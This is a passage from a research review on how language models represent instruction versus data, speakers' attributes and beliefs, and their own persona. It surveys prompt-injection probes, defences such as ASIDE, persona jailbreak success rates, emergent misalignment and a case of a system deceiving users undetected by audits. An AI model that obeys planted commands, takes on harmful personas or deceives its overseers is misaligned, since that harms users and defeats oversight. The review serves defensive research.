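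This failure may come partly from the team fitting each direction to a different contrast. The tool-output direction separates commands from text to process, the Slack direction separates obedience from resistance, and the memory direction separates trusted system memory from untrusted retrieved memory. Directions for these contrasts might differ even within one channel. But directions fitted to obedience and resistance in one AgentDojo environment had little effect in another, so the channel itself probably matters too.

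Detecting the distinction between commands to carry out and text to process depends much less on the channel the text came from than changing the model's behaviour does. When Yu and colleagues removed the directions that identify the channel, the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.972 to 0.958. A model can therefore represent the distinction similarly across channels, even though the direction that changes its behaviour depends on the channel.

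The effect also depends on which tokens are edited and at which layer. In 96 AgentDojo runs chosen for a high attack rate, editing the planted command's tokens at layer 20 lowered attack success from 84% to 28%, and editing the last token before the reply lowered it to 31%. Editing a random token left it at 83%. At layer 24, editing the last token was much less effective in long runs. In runs with three or more steps, attacks succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 39% for the same edit at layer 20. Editing the whole tool output at layer 24 lowered the overall rate from 54% to 32%. One likely reason is that the last token can still draw on the command through attention if the command itself is unedited.

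### When two commands conflict

Sometimes a conversation gives the model two commands and it can't obey both. *Who is In Charge?* examined how Llama-3.1-8B represents its choice between them. Some of the paper's 120,000 prompts put one command in the system message and a conflicting one in the user message. The others put both commands in the user message and attributed them to sources of different standing: a CEO and an intern, the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority of professionals.

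Probes on the last token before the reply predicted which command the model would follow, with AUROCs above 0.89. The directions for the three social conflicts were similar, but the direction for system–user conflicts was nearly at right angles to all of them. This is weak evidence of separate subspaces, since probes for the same property can also give very different directions. The similarity among the social conflicts strengthens the evidence, because it shows that the method can find a shared direction when one exists.

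The study also estimated how much attention to each command raised or lowered the score of the first word of the reply. The two commands had opposite effects on the score in 26% of system–user conflicts and 16% of majority–minority conflicts. In those cases, the system's command supported the model's word 11% of the time, while the majority's command supported it 72% of the time. So the model seems to detect system–user conflicts more often than majority–minority ones, but it favours the system's command much less often than the majority's.

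The steering experiment was meant to give the system message the influence that social authority has on the model. The steering vector was the average state for majority–minority conflicts minus the average state for system–user conflicts. In one example, the system command was to use the word "like" at least ten times, and the user's command was to use it fewer than twice. Strong steering produced 20 uses. With the commands swapped, the same steering produced 339 uses, which violated the system message.

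The paper concludes that the vector strengthens obedience whoever gives the order. This would fit a model that represents "carry this out" separately from "this came from the system". However, the evidence is a few examples in which the model's writing was breaking down, and that damage could explain much of the result. The reply with 339 uses repeated one meaningless phrase. In the word-count example, strong steering shortened the reply whichever way the commands were arranged, and a random vector could shorten it too.

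### Detecting a command without resisting it

Security researchers usually ask a narrower question, which is whether a model's states reveal that someone has planted a command. One early approach looks for *task drift*. Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), as Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, summarize their work, compared a model's activations before and after it processed external text:

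change = h(after) − h(before)

Ordinary data should leave the model's task unchanged, while a planted command may add a task and shift the model's activations in an unusual way.

Dong and colleagues extended this kind of monitoring to agents that take many steps. They defined *exposure* as the presence of a planted command in the latest tool result, whether or not the model obeys it, and trained linear probes to detect it from the model's activations just before each of its turns. They trained on 8 combinations of system prompt, environment and attack type, then tested on 16 combinations where all three were new. Across eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the best layer's AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. Probes on the base versions of two models, before chat training, reached 0.964 and 0.945, so the signal doesn't depend on training a model to be a cautious assistant.

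These probes detect planted commands very well, but the exposure label doesn't test whether they can tell planted commands from instructions in a file that the user wants the agent to follow. To find out what the probes respond to, Dong and colleagues asked each model to choose between paired statements about its situation and compared the answers with the probe's scores. For Qwen3-8B, the best match among 128 statements was "A tool output contains a directive about how I should respond." That statement would be equally true if the model had read a file whose instructions the user had asked it to follow.

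The exposure signal can be strong even when the model obeys a planted command, which Dong and colleagues call a *knowledge–action gap*. They had another model rewrite planted commands until they worked, and the probes still reached AUROCs of 0.999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.992 for Gemma-4-31B.

Gupta and Tembey then examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B encountered a planted command and the probe detected it. They report that in 47.0% of the turns, the model identified the risk in its written reasoning but did nothing to defend itself. In another 30.9%, it never mentioned the risk in its reasoning. When its reasoning did include an effective defence, the attack eventually failed 92.9% of the time.

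Dong and colleagues used the probe to trigger warnings to the model. When the probe's score passed a threshold, software inserted a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning on that turn and the next three. On difficult AgentDojo tasks, this cut attack success from 47.2% to 2.9% in Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to 0% in Qwen3.5-27B. Inserting the warning on every turn worked about as well against attacks, but it lowered Qwen3.5-27B's success on harmless tasks from 92.4% to 82.4%. Success fell only to 89.7% when the probe triggered the warning.

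The probe's main benefit here is identifying when to intervene. For Qwen3.5-27B, adding a safety reminder to every tool result cut attack success to 0.1%, with 89.0% success on harmless tasks. The same reminder left attack success at 18.2% for Qwen3-8B, so the probe helped that model much more. The experiment doesn't show that either model uses the exposure signal, because the software read the signal and the model responded to the inserted words.

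### Presence, recognition and influence

An internal signal can reflect at least three things about a planted command: that it is present, that the model recognizes it as suspicious, or that it influences the reply. Gupta and Tembey's full comparison covers five methods, with 2,000 attacks per model and the same 1,000 harmless prompts for every method. It reports separate AUROCs for successful and failed attacks.

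| Method | What it measures | Qwen, worked | Qwen, failed | Gemma, worked | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Whether the last prompt token resembles those of prompts with planted commands | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Jacobian lens | Whether attack-related concepts are active | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Exposure probe | Whether the state before the reply resembles that of an exposed agent | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
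| Role probe | How strongly the model represents the external text as system text | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention Tracker | How far attention has moved from the user's task to the external text | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

On both models, the first two methods were better at detecting attacks that failed, and the other three were better at detecting attacks that worked. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant command is easy to recognize and therefore to reject, while a subtler one can affect the reply without producing a strong sign of recognition. A detector with a high overall score could therefore miss many of the successful attacks, which matter most.

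Attention Tracker first finds attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention step, that react strongly to simple planted commands. It then measures where those heads attend at the end of the prompt:

focus = attention to the task / (attention to the task + attention to the external text)

The attack score is 1 minus the average focus. If the heads give 0.3 of their attention to the task and 0.1 to the external text, the focus is 0.75 and the score is 0.25.

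Gupta and Tembey had to adapt the methods, which limits what the comparison can show. The exposure probe was trained on agents working over several turns, but here it scored single prompts. Every prompt also explicitly labelled the task and the external content, and real conversations often lack such labels. The Jacobian lens score includes readings from the first 20 tokens of the reply. In a failed attack, the model may already be refusing or describing the command in those tokens, so the score may partly reflect what the model is writing rather than earlier recognition of the command.

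The choice of attacks creates another problem, mainly for Gemma. To get more successful attacks, the researchers replaced some failures with rewritten versions that worked, which included an added passage presenting the command as authoritative. These rewritten versions make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen. A method that responded to the added passage would appear to detect success. This can't explain the result for attention, where the difference between successful and failed attacks is about 0.25 on both models. It could explain more of the result for the exposure probe, where the difference is 0.06 on Qwen and 0.24 on Gemma.

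The study BASIS also supports this distinction. Gupta and Tembey report that its detector for planted commands had an AUROC of 1.000, but only 0.707 when used to predict which attacks would succeed. A separate detector trained to predict success reached 0.953.

None of these comparisons shows that attention to a command causes the model to follow it. Chen and colleagues tested this for legitimate instructions by removing what attention carries from a rule to the tokens of the reply. Three models that had always produced the format the rule specified did so only 2% to 5% of the time after the removal. These models therefore use what attention carries from the rule, at least when choosing a format.

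Strengthening the same contribution, even to 16 times its normal level, didn't correct failures to follow a rule. But when the models had ignored a fact in the prompt, doubling that fact's contribution restored the right choice in 43.7% of cases. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' existing preference for the wrong word, which was much stronger in the rule failures. A model can therefore represent a sentence as a rule, and attend to it, without giving it enough weight to determine the reply.

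### Marking every token as instruction or data

Other researchers have tried to build the boundary into the model, so that it doesn't have to infer the boundary from a few tags. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, argue that tags are a fragile signal because only a few tokens carry them, and their effect may fade over a long text. Their method adds a learned vector to every token, depending on whether it belongs to the system message, the user's message, external data or the model's output:

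input vector = vector for the word + vector for the segment

This method adds only four vectors to the model, which learns them during fine-tuning. In tests, average robustness to attacks rose by up to 15.75 percentage points on one benchmark and 18.68 on another.

ASIDE makes a larger change by rotating the vectors of data tokens by 90 degrees and leaving those of instruction tokens as they are. It divides each data token's vector into pairs of numbers and turns every pair (a, b) into (−b, a). For example, (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3). The length is still 5, and the dot product of the two pairs is −12 + 12 = 0, so they are at right angles. The word "delete" therefore enters the model as one of two very different vectors, depending on whether it is in an instruction or in data. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to work with the rotated vectors.

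Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six base models on about 52,000 ordinary tasks, with no examples of attacks. They compared ASIDE with segment vectors and with standard models, which had special tokens around the data and a prompt explaining which part was which. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction in either the instructions or the data. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction only in the first case. ASIDE models scored 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than the standard models, usually with little change in how well they did their tasks.

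It also made planted commands less effective. Averaged over the models, attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of attacks and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The gains were uneven, and a few combinations of model and benchmark got slightly worse.

Segment vectors did much worse in Zverev and colleagues' comparison than in Wu and colleagues'. Both teams tested Llama-2-13B on versions of the same benchmark, but Zverev and colleagues found almost no benefit from segment vectors. The teams trained their models differently, and Zverev and colleagues were comparing segment vectors with a method of their own, so this result doesn't settle how well segment vectors can work.

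Probes on Llama 3.1 8B suggest why the methods might differ. With either method, a probe could perfectly separate instruction tokens from data tokens at the input. In later layers, the probe's accuracy fell to about the standard model's level with segment vectors but stayed higher with ASIDE. When commands were planted in the data, a direction for "this is an instruction" was active on 15% of their tokens with ASIDE, down from 39%.

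Zverev and colleagues then switched the planted commands to the vectors used for instruction tokens, while leaving the rest of the data rotated. The model carried out the commands almost twice as often. The words were identical in both conditions, so this is direct evidence that the marking affects which commands an ASIDE model carries out.

Both methods require software to identify which text is data before the model processes it. An email program can mark every email it fetches. But if a user pastes an email into a request to shorten it, the software receives a single block of user text, and the model again has to find the boundary between the request and the email. A fixed mark can also be wrong when a user wants the model to follow instructions in a file, because the software would label those instructions as data.

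## What the model represents about each party

The boundary between a request and a pasted email also affects what a model should conclude about people. If the email's author is furious, a reply that tries to calm the user down is aimed at the wrong person. To avoid this mistake, the model has to link each property, such as an age, an emotion or a belief, to the person who has it, which is called *binding*.

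An ordinary probe can't show that a model binds properties to the parties that have them, because it may detect anger in a conversation even if the model doesn't represent who is angry. Evidence of binding requires texts with at least two parties, where the properties stay the same and only the party that has each one changes.

### Two people and two countries

Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asks for Bob's city. A model that had stored only the two names and the two countries could not answer. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models solve this problem by adding a matching mark to each member of a pair:

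state of a name = f(name) + b(k)

state of a country = g(country) + c(k)

Here k is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second, and b(k) and c(k) are *binding vectors*. The model identifies Bob's country as the one whose mark has the same k as Bob's.

They tested this on LLaMA-30B by swapping the marks while leaving the names and countries unchanged. They estimated c(1) − c(0) from 500 samples, added it to the state of the first country and subtracted it from the state of the second. Accuracy on questions about the first person fell from 0.99 to 0.00, because the model now gave each person the other's city. Swapping the marks on the names had the same effect. Swapping both sets brought accuracy back to 0.97, so the edits were probably not just damaging the model. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

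The marks are fairly general. In a task with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the task's own marks with marks from a task about coloured shapes. Accuracy was 0.71, compared with 0.88 for the original marks and 0.33 for guessing. But they also found a question-answering task where the model used a different mechanism.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), a later paper covering nine models and ten binding tasks, reports that retrieval by position works well for items introduced near the beginning or end of a long context but becomes unreliable in the middle. Models compensate with two other mechanisms, one that uses the content of the paired item and one that points directly to the item they need. Binding would be harder in a group chat with many participants than it is with Alice and Bob.

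### Models of the user

Users rarely state their age or education, so a model that adapts to them has to infer these things. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for such inferences in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model. They generated 13,900 conversations by having language models play users of a given age, gender, education level or socioeconomic status. They ended each conversation with the words "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute, and trained probes on the last token. The best probes were 94% to 98% accurate on conversations not used in training.

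They trained a second set of probes on the last token of the user's message, where the model is preparing to answer a request. These were slightly less accurate but better for steering. For each attribute, the team asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it and steered the model in opposite directions, for example towards an older adult and towards an adolescent. They then asked GPT-4 to match each reply to its setting. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and GPT-4 was right for 93% to 100% of questions with the second set of probes and 80% to 93% with the first.

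Steering could change the factual claims in a reply as well as its tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model before steering suggested both direct and connecting flights. After being steered to represent the user as having low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

Chen and colleagues built these probes into a dashboard called TalkTuner, which shows the model's current estimate of each attribute beside the chat. Users can correct an estimate by setting an attribute to 0% or 100%, and the model then answers again. The 19 people who tried it appreciated seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers and gave them a greater sense of control. Sixteen of them were students or researchers, so other users might react differently.

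The experiments show that LLaMa2Chat-13B can use information along these directions, but give only weak evidence that it binds that information to the user. Each training conversation had one human participant, whose age would tend to affect the topics as well as the wording. The "child" direction could therefore mean "the user is a child" or "this conversation involves children". Steering doesn't distinguish these meanings, because either would make the replies more suitable for a child.

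### When the user changes

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* (2025) built on the age conversations to test what happens when a second person takes over. It used Llama-3.2-3B and 96 new conversations in which the first two user messages came from one age group and the next three from another. In the half where the first user announced the change, the age probe switched almost immediately. Without an announcement, the switch took between zero and two turns on average, depending on the new user's age group.

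In one of the announced switches, a child who has been asking about dinosaurs goes to bed, and the child's mother asks for dinosaur activities for a six-year-old. The topic is still childish and the message mentions a child's age, but the user is now an adult. A probe that classifies such messages correctly must be responding to more than the topic. In the two announced switches from child to adult that the study follows message by message, the probe gave "adult" a high probability as soon as the user announced the switch. But it may have relied on single words such as "mother", because the study also found that nouns associated with an age group had a causal effect on the probe's output.

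The probe detected switches to an adolescent fastest, identifying every one immediately, even when nobody announced it. This speed may be partly an artefact, because the study also found that the model's states form a smooth progression from child to older adult. A conversation that mixes a child's messages with an adult's could therefore produce a state near "adolescent" without the model having identified one. In one unannounced switch from child to adult, the probe did output "adolescent" before "adult".

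The model was much worse at reporting the user's age than the probe was at reading it. When asked to choose an age group, it overwhelmingly said "child". It also did badly when asked for the code word assigned to the right group. Steering towards the user's true age group improved both kinds of answer, and steering away from it made them worse.

The study describes this improvement as unlocking latent knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the experimenter supplied the answer, since choosing the steering direction required knowing the user's age. Steering towards a wrong age group would test this. If the model reported the wrong age just as readily, the improvement would show only that the direction affects what the model reports, not that steering helped it retrieve what it had inferred.

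### Whose emotion is it?

Many models have readable representations of emotion. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) found in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models* that directions for emotions in Llama and Gemma models transfer well between datasets. This shows that the directions are fairly general, but it doesn't show whose emotion they represent.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents which speaker an emotion belongs to. They generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and gave each speaker a randomly chosen emotion. For each of 171 emotions, they calculated four vectors, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn they measured.

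| | Measured in the human's turns | Measured in the assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | present speaker | other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | other speaker | present speaker |

The model seems to represent a party's emotions by whether that party is speaking, rather than keeping one fixed record for the user and another for the assistant. The vector for an angry human during the human's turn closely resembles the one for an angry assistant during the assistant's turn. Likewise, the vector for an angry human during the assistant's turn resembles the one for an angry assistant during the human's turn. The present-speaker and other-speaker vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. The pattern remained when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2".

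The model therefore distinguishes the current speaker from the other speaker, rather than the user from the assistant. By contrast, the mark that some models put on their own messages is tied to the assistant role, no matter who is currently speaking. Tracking speakers relative to the current turn lets a model reuse what it learned from novels and interviews, which have no assistant.

Steering gave some evidence that the model uses both kinds of vector. The researchers steered the model's replies to the greeting "Hi, Claude." With the present-speaker vector for "afraid", the model wrote that it didn't know what to do and needed help. With the other-speaker vector for "afraid", it told the user they were safe. The other-speaker vector for "angry" produced an apology. These are single examples, and several steered replies were incoherent.

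The other-speaker vectors also seem to include the present speaker's reaction. The present-speaker vectors closest to "the other speaker is angry" are those for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosines of 0.33 to 0.36. This makes the apology harder to interpret, because the vector may have led the model to represent the user as angry, or it may have made the model apologetic directly.

Even an emotion vector measured in the user's turn doesn't always represent what the user feels. In one prompt, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol. Raising the dose in the prompt from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams increased the "terrified" vector's activation during the user's message. Sofroniew and colleagues attribute this to the model's assessment of the situation.

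The model can also reactivate its representation of the emotion of someone who isn't speaking. In 16 scenarios, a text gave two people different emotions and then mentioned each person again. At each new mention, the representation of that person's emotion became active in later layers, while that of the other person's emotion stayed low. This is good evidence that the model binds each emotion to a person, because both emotions were in the text and only the mention determined which one became active.

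The team also looked for a representation of a speaker's emotion that stays active throughout a conversation. A probe trained on five kinds of dialogue identified the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with about 7% by chance. But the ordinary documents that activated the probe most had little emotional content, so the researchers did not conclude that the probe detected a persistent emotional state. The model may instead keep the information at earlier tokens and retrieve it through attention when relevant.

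### What a character believes

Beliefs are harder to bind than ages or emotions because two people can hold contradictory beliefs about the same thing. Psychologists test whether children understand this with *false-belief* stories, in which something changes while a character isn't looking.

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories such as one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers added a statement about what the pitcher contains and trained two sets of probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B. One set predicted whether the statement was true in the story, and the other predicted whether Noor would believe it. Many heads carried information about whether the statement was true. Probes for Noor's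 belief did no better than guessing on most heads, but exceeded 80% accuracy on a small group in the middle layers.

The probes for the first kind show only that the model tracks what is true in the story. The paper calls this the model's own belief, but the model could do it without taking the story to be true.

Zhu and colleagues then steered the heads and asked two-choice questions about characters' beliefs:

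| Steering direction | Character has a true belief | Character has a false belief | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Statement true for the character | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Statement false in the story | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| True for the character and false in the story | 85% | 66% | 58% |

A direction for disagreement between the character's belief and the story helped, but a direction for the character's belief alone did not. Part of the gain could come from a general bias towards the old state, since accuracy fell when the character had seen the change. But the share of stories in which the model got both versions right nearly doubled, which a bias alone would not explain.

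A model's representations of other people's beliefs are also less stable than its representations of the facts. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they improve with model size and instruction tuning, but shift with changes in the prompt that should make no difference.

### Looking back for the answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model retrieves a character's belief when asked about it. In their stories, Bob might fill one container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. The model marks each person, container and drink as first or second, much like the binding vectors for Alice and Bob. When asked what Carla believes her container holds, it first identifies the answer as the second drink, and only later retrieves the word "coffee". The researchers call this a *lookback* because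 the last token holds a pointer that attention uses to look back at the stored information.

A patching experiment shows the two steps separately. The researchers took states from another story, where Carla came first and filled her container with tea, and patched them into the last token of the original. The model should then output "tea" if the states contained the answer itself, or "beer", which is wrong in both stories, if they contained only a pointer to the first drink. In Llama-3-70B, patches between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", and patches after layer 56 produced "tea". The result held across 80 stories.

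| Layers | What the patches located |
|---|---|
| 20–34 | Order marks at the words for the people and containers |
| 33–38 | Those marks, copied to the words for the drinks |
| 34–52 | A pointer to the right drink, at the last token |
| After 56 | The drink itself, at the last token |

This is one of the most convincing causal tests in this area because a patch that only copied the other story's answer could not produce the predicted answer, "beer".

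Whether the mechanism is specifically about belief is less clear. When neither character can see the other, each has a correct belief about their own container and none about the other's, so the model could answer by tracking who filled what. A second set of stories adds a sentence saying whether one character can observe the other. Prakash and colleagues made the model treat an unaware character as aware by patching that sentence in layers 10 to 23, or by patching the question and answer tokens after layer 31. Between these ranges, they had to patch both together. They infer that another lookback connects the sentence to the question, but with only two characters they could not determine exactly what information it carries.

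### Do models need a concept of other minds?

A false belief, like an old photograph, represents how things were and doesn't update when the world changes. If a model handles the two in the same way, it can succeed on false-belief stories without a mechanism specific to minds.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, compared how Qwen2.5-14B handles beliefs with how it handles photographs and Python code. In Python, "b = a.copy()" makes b a separate list that keeps its old values when a changes, while "b = a" makes both names refer to the same list. The researchers patched one attention head at a time and measured how far each patch shifted the model's answer.

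Attention heads around layers 29 to 35 responded to whether the belief, photograph or code variable no longer matched the current state of affairs, and later heads retrieved the answer. Across the earlier heads, the pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.90 with the pattern for code and at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs.

As a stronger test, Sahin and colleagues took directions from all three tasks and added them to 22 divergence heads during belief questions. Compared with random directions, the photograph directions changed the gap between the scores of the two possible answers by 23.2 points, the belief directions by 20.9 and the code directions by 15.6. Transfer to the code task was weaker, with the belief and photograph directions producing 36% and 39% of the effect of the code directions. The tasks therefore largely share a mechanism, though the researchers don't rule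 out that some computation is specific to beliefs.

This fits Zhu and colleagues' steering result, where the useful direction also represented disagreement with the facts. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) presents a related idea in its title, that models hold the value in one shared place and separate belief from reality by how they route information. The ability to separate the two also seems to begin before chat training. *Mechanist* (2026) identifies "belief heads" in Pythia-1B and reports that they form during pretraining, at about the time the model becomes able to answer questions about beliefs.

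A signal that a belief differs from reality still doesn't identify whose belief it is. If Bob and Carla both hold outdated beliefs, the signal applies to both, so the model also needs something like the order marks to tell them apart.

### One message with several voices

Most of these experiments use clearly separated speakers or named characters, which ordinary chats often lack. Three common cases help show how far the results extend.

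In the first, a user speaks for someone else: "My father is 82 and terrified of his operation. What should he ask the surgeon?" The emotion results suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could link the fear to the father and retrieve it at the word "he". The age probes are more likely to go wrong, because cues like "82" and "operation" could lead them to classify the user as an older adult.

In the second case, two people share a thread. Both have the user role, and their messages may not include names. The age study tested only whether the second user replaces the first in the probe's output, so a model that kept no information about the first user would get a perfect score. The present-and-other-speaker code also becomes ambiguous with three parties, because while the second user is speaking, "the other speaker" could be the first user or the assistant.

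In the third, a user quotes the assistant: "You said you were certain the museum opens on Mondays, but I'm outside and it's closed." The certainty belongs to the assistant's earlier message, and the user believes the opposite. The divergence heads might treat the quotation like an old photograph, which would help. Assigning it to the right speaker is harder. Ye and colleagues found that text in an assistant's style still looks like assistant text under another tag, so a model may attribute a quotation to itself whether the quotation is genuine or invented.

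Feng and Steinhardt's method of swapping marks could test the second case. Two users in one thread would each mention a different allergy, and one would later ask for a recipe. If swapping the users' marks made the model avoid the other user's allergen, and swapping the allergies' marks as well made it avoid the right one again, the model would be using a binding between each user and their allergy.

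## The character the model is playing

The model also takes part in the conversation, and its persona can change while its role stays the same. A model could therefore identify all its own messages correctly and still have departed from the character its developers intended. Prompts often don't describe a persona, and the default character then has to come from training.

### Training as a choice among characters

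Training has two main stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust it so that its replies in the assistant's turn become helpful and safe. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out Anthropic's theory of what post-training does. It has four premises:

1. Pre-training teaches a model to simulate many personas, because predicting a novel or a forum thread requires modelling the people in it.
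2. Post-training changes how probable each persona is in the assistant's turn. Each training reply counts as evidence about what sort of character the assistant is.
3. The result is still a range of possible personas, so the conversation itself can shift which one appears.
4. The persona's traits largely determine how the AI assistant behaves.

The idea predates its name. Marks and colleagues credit several earlier writers, including Shanahan and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that role-play and simulation are useful ways to understand language models.

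The update in the second premise resembles Bayes' rule. For a character c, a request x and a training reply y:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) × P(c)

Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to the assistant being a careful engineer and 10% to it being a saboteur (these numbers are invented). Developers then train it on insecure code that nobody asked for, which the engineer would write 1% of the time and the saboteur 50%. Multiplying each character's initial probability by its chance of writing such code gives 0.009 for the engineer and 0.05 for the saboteur, so the saboteur's probability rises to 0.05 / 0.059, or about 85%. This would explain *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained only to write insecure code also starts to express a desire to harm people.

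If the user asks for insecure code, both characters would supply it, so the probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1. The theory therefore predicts that adding such a request to the training prompts would prevent the wider change, and Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which it did.

### Is the persona the whole explanation?

The main objection is that something other than the persona may also direct the model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues treat this as an open question and describe a range of views. At one extreme, the model has its own goals and plays the assistant only to serve them. At the other, it is a neutral simulator, like an operating system, and all goals belong to the characters it runs. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between characters to pursue a goal that none of them has.

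They illustrate the middle view with a model trained to answer questions well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who honestly doesn't know. In the second case, the system deceives the user although the character isn't lying, so an audit of the character's honesty would find nothing wrong.

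One experiment counts against the pure simulator view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a *user's* message about a coin flip, where heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many variants, its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%. So the assistant's preferences affect text the assistant isn't supposed to be writing. The underlying model may have acquired those preferences, or the persona's traits may carry over into everything the model writes. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

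Evidence from models' internals mostly favours the theory. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on its post-trained version, and in one study that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% of features were new. They warn that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

### From persona vectors to the Assistant Axis

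If post-training selects among existing characters, a model's activations should reflect which one it is playing. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues looked for individual traits in activations using *persona vectors*. Each vector is the difference between a model's mean activations when it shows a trait, such as sycophancy, and when it shows the opposite. Steering a model along one of these vectors produces the corresponding trait. Prompts and training both shift a model along the same vectors, as we would expect if training selects characters much as a prompt does.

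*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026) mapped whole characters instead of single traits. The team drew up 275 roles, including *gamer*, *oracle* and *hive*, and wrote five system prompts for each. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role from each model. The team also collected the default assistant's answers to these questions.

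Another model judged whether each response played the role fully, played it while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it. For each role, the researchers then averaged the middle-layer residual stream over all tokens of the responses in each of the first two categories. This gave up to two *role vectors* per role, and 377 to 463 per model.

They analysed these vectors with *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. A few directions capture most of the variation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that explaining 70% of it takes 4 directions for Gemma, 8 for Qwen and 19 for Llama. However, these directions explain only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat replies, which also reflects the replies' content and syntax.

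The first component is very similar in all three models. Roles such as *bard* and *ghost* lie towards one end, and *evaluator* and *consultant* towards the other. The default assistant sits almost at the edge, only 3% of the range from the end, whereas on the next nine components it lies well inside the range. This suggested a simpler definition, the *Assistant Axis*:

a = mean(default assistant) − mean(role vectors of fully played characters)

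At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between this axis and the first component is above 0.71 in every model. The team recommends the difference of means because the first component might capture something different in another model.

The axis has the same weakness as the role probes. A bard's replies differ from a consultant's in vocabulary and rhythm as well as character, and averaging over their tokens captures all these differences. Gemma's base model had nearly identical components, but they were measured while it read the chat model's responses. This shows that the base model distinguishes these kinds of text, but it doesn't show that it was playing the characters.

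### Steering along the axis

Steering gives stronger evidence that the axis affects which character a model plays. Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles near the assistant end of the axis, such as *lawyer* and *debugger*, which models usually adopt while still calling themselves an AI. When Qwen was told to be a debugger and asked its name, it answered "Qwen". When it was steered away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years' experience. All three models took on new identities more often under this steering, though Qwen tended to take on human ones and Gemma nonhuman ones. Stronger steering often made the models write in a mystical, theatrical style.

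Steering in the other direction, towards the assistant, significantly reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time across 1,100 combinations of persona and question, while the questions alone drew harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. With steering, the models seldom refused outright and usually gave a harmless answer instead. For example, Llama suggested a boycott where it had previously suggested sabotage.

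*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) compared the axis with the refusal direction in smaller Llama and Qwen models and found cosines of −0.118 and −0.060, so the two are nearly at right angles. This makes it unlikely that the axis is just a refusal direction.

To find out what the axis represents before post-training, Lu and colleagues took it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base models as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". When steered towards the assistant, the base models described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The axis therefore seems to build on helpful human characters the model learned in pre-training, with the idea of being an AI added later. This supports the persona selection model more directly than the matching components do, because the axis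 changed what the base models wrote.

### Which conversations move a model

*Persona drift* is a model's gradual departure from its intended character during a conversation. Lu and colleagues had three frontier models play users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of each kind, each lasting up to 15 turns. The models under study had no system prompt. The researchers averaged the activations in each reply and projected the average onto the axis.

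The models stayed close to their default during coding and writing help. They moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user. Some kinds of message had clear effects:

| Messages that kept the model near its default | Messages that moved it away |
|---|---|
| Requests for a bounded task, such as a checklist | Pressure to reflect on its own workings |
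| Technical questions | Demands to describe what it experiences |
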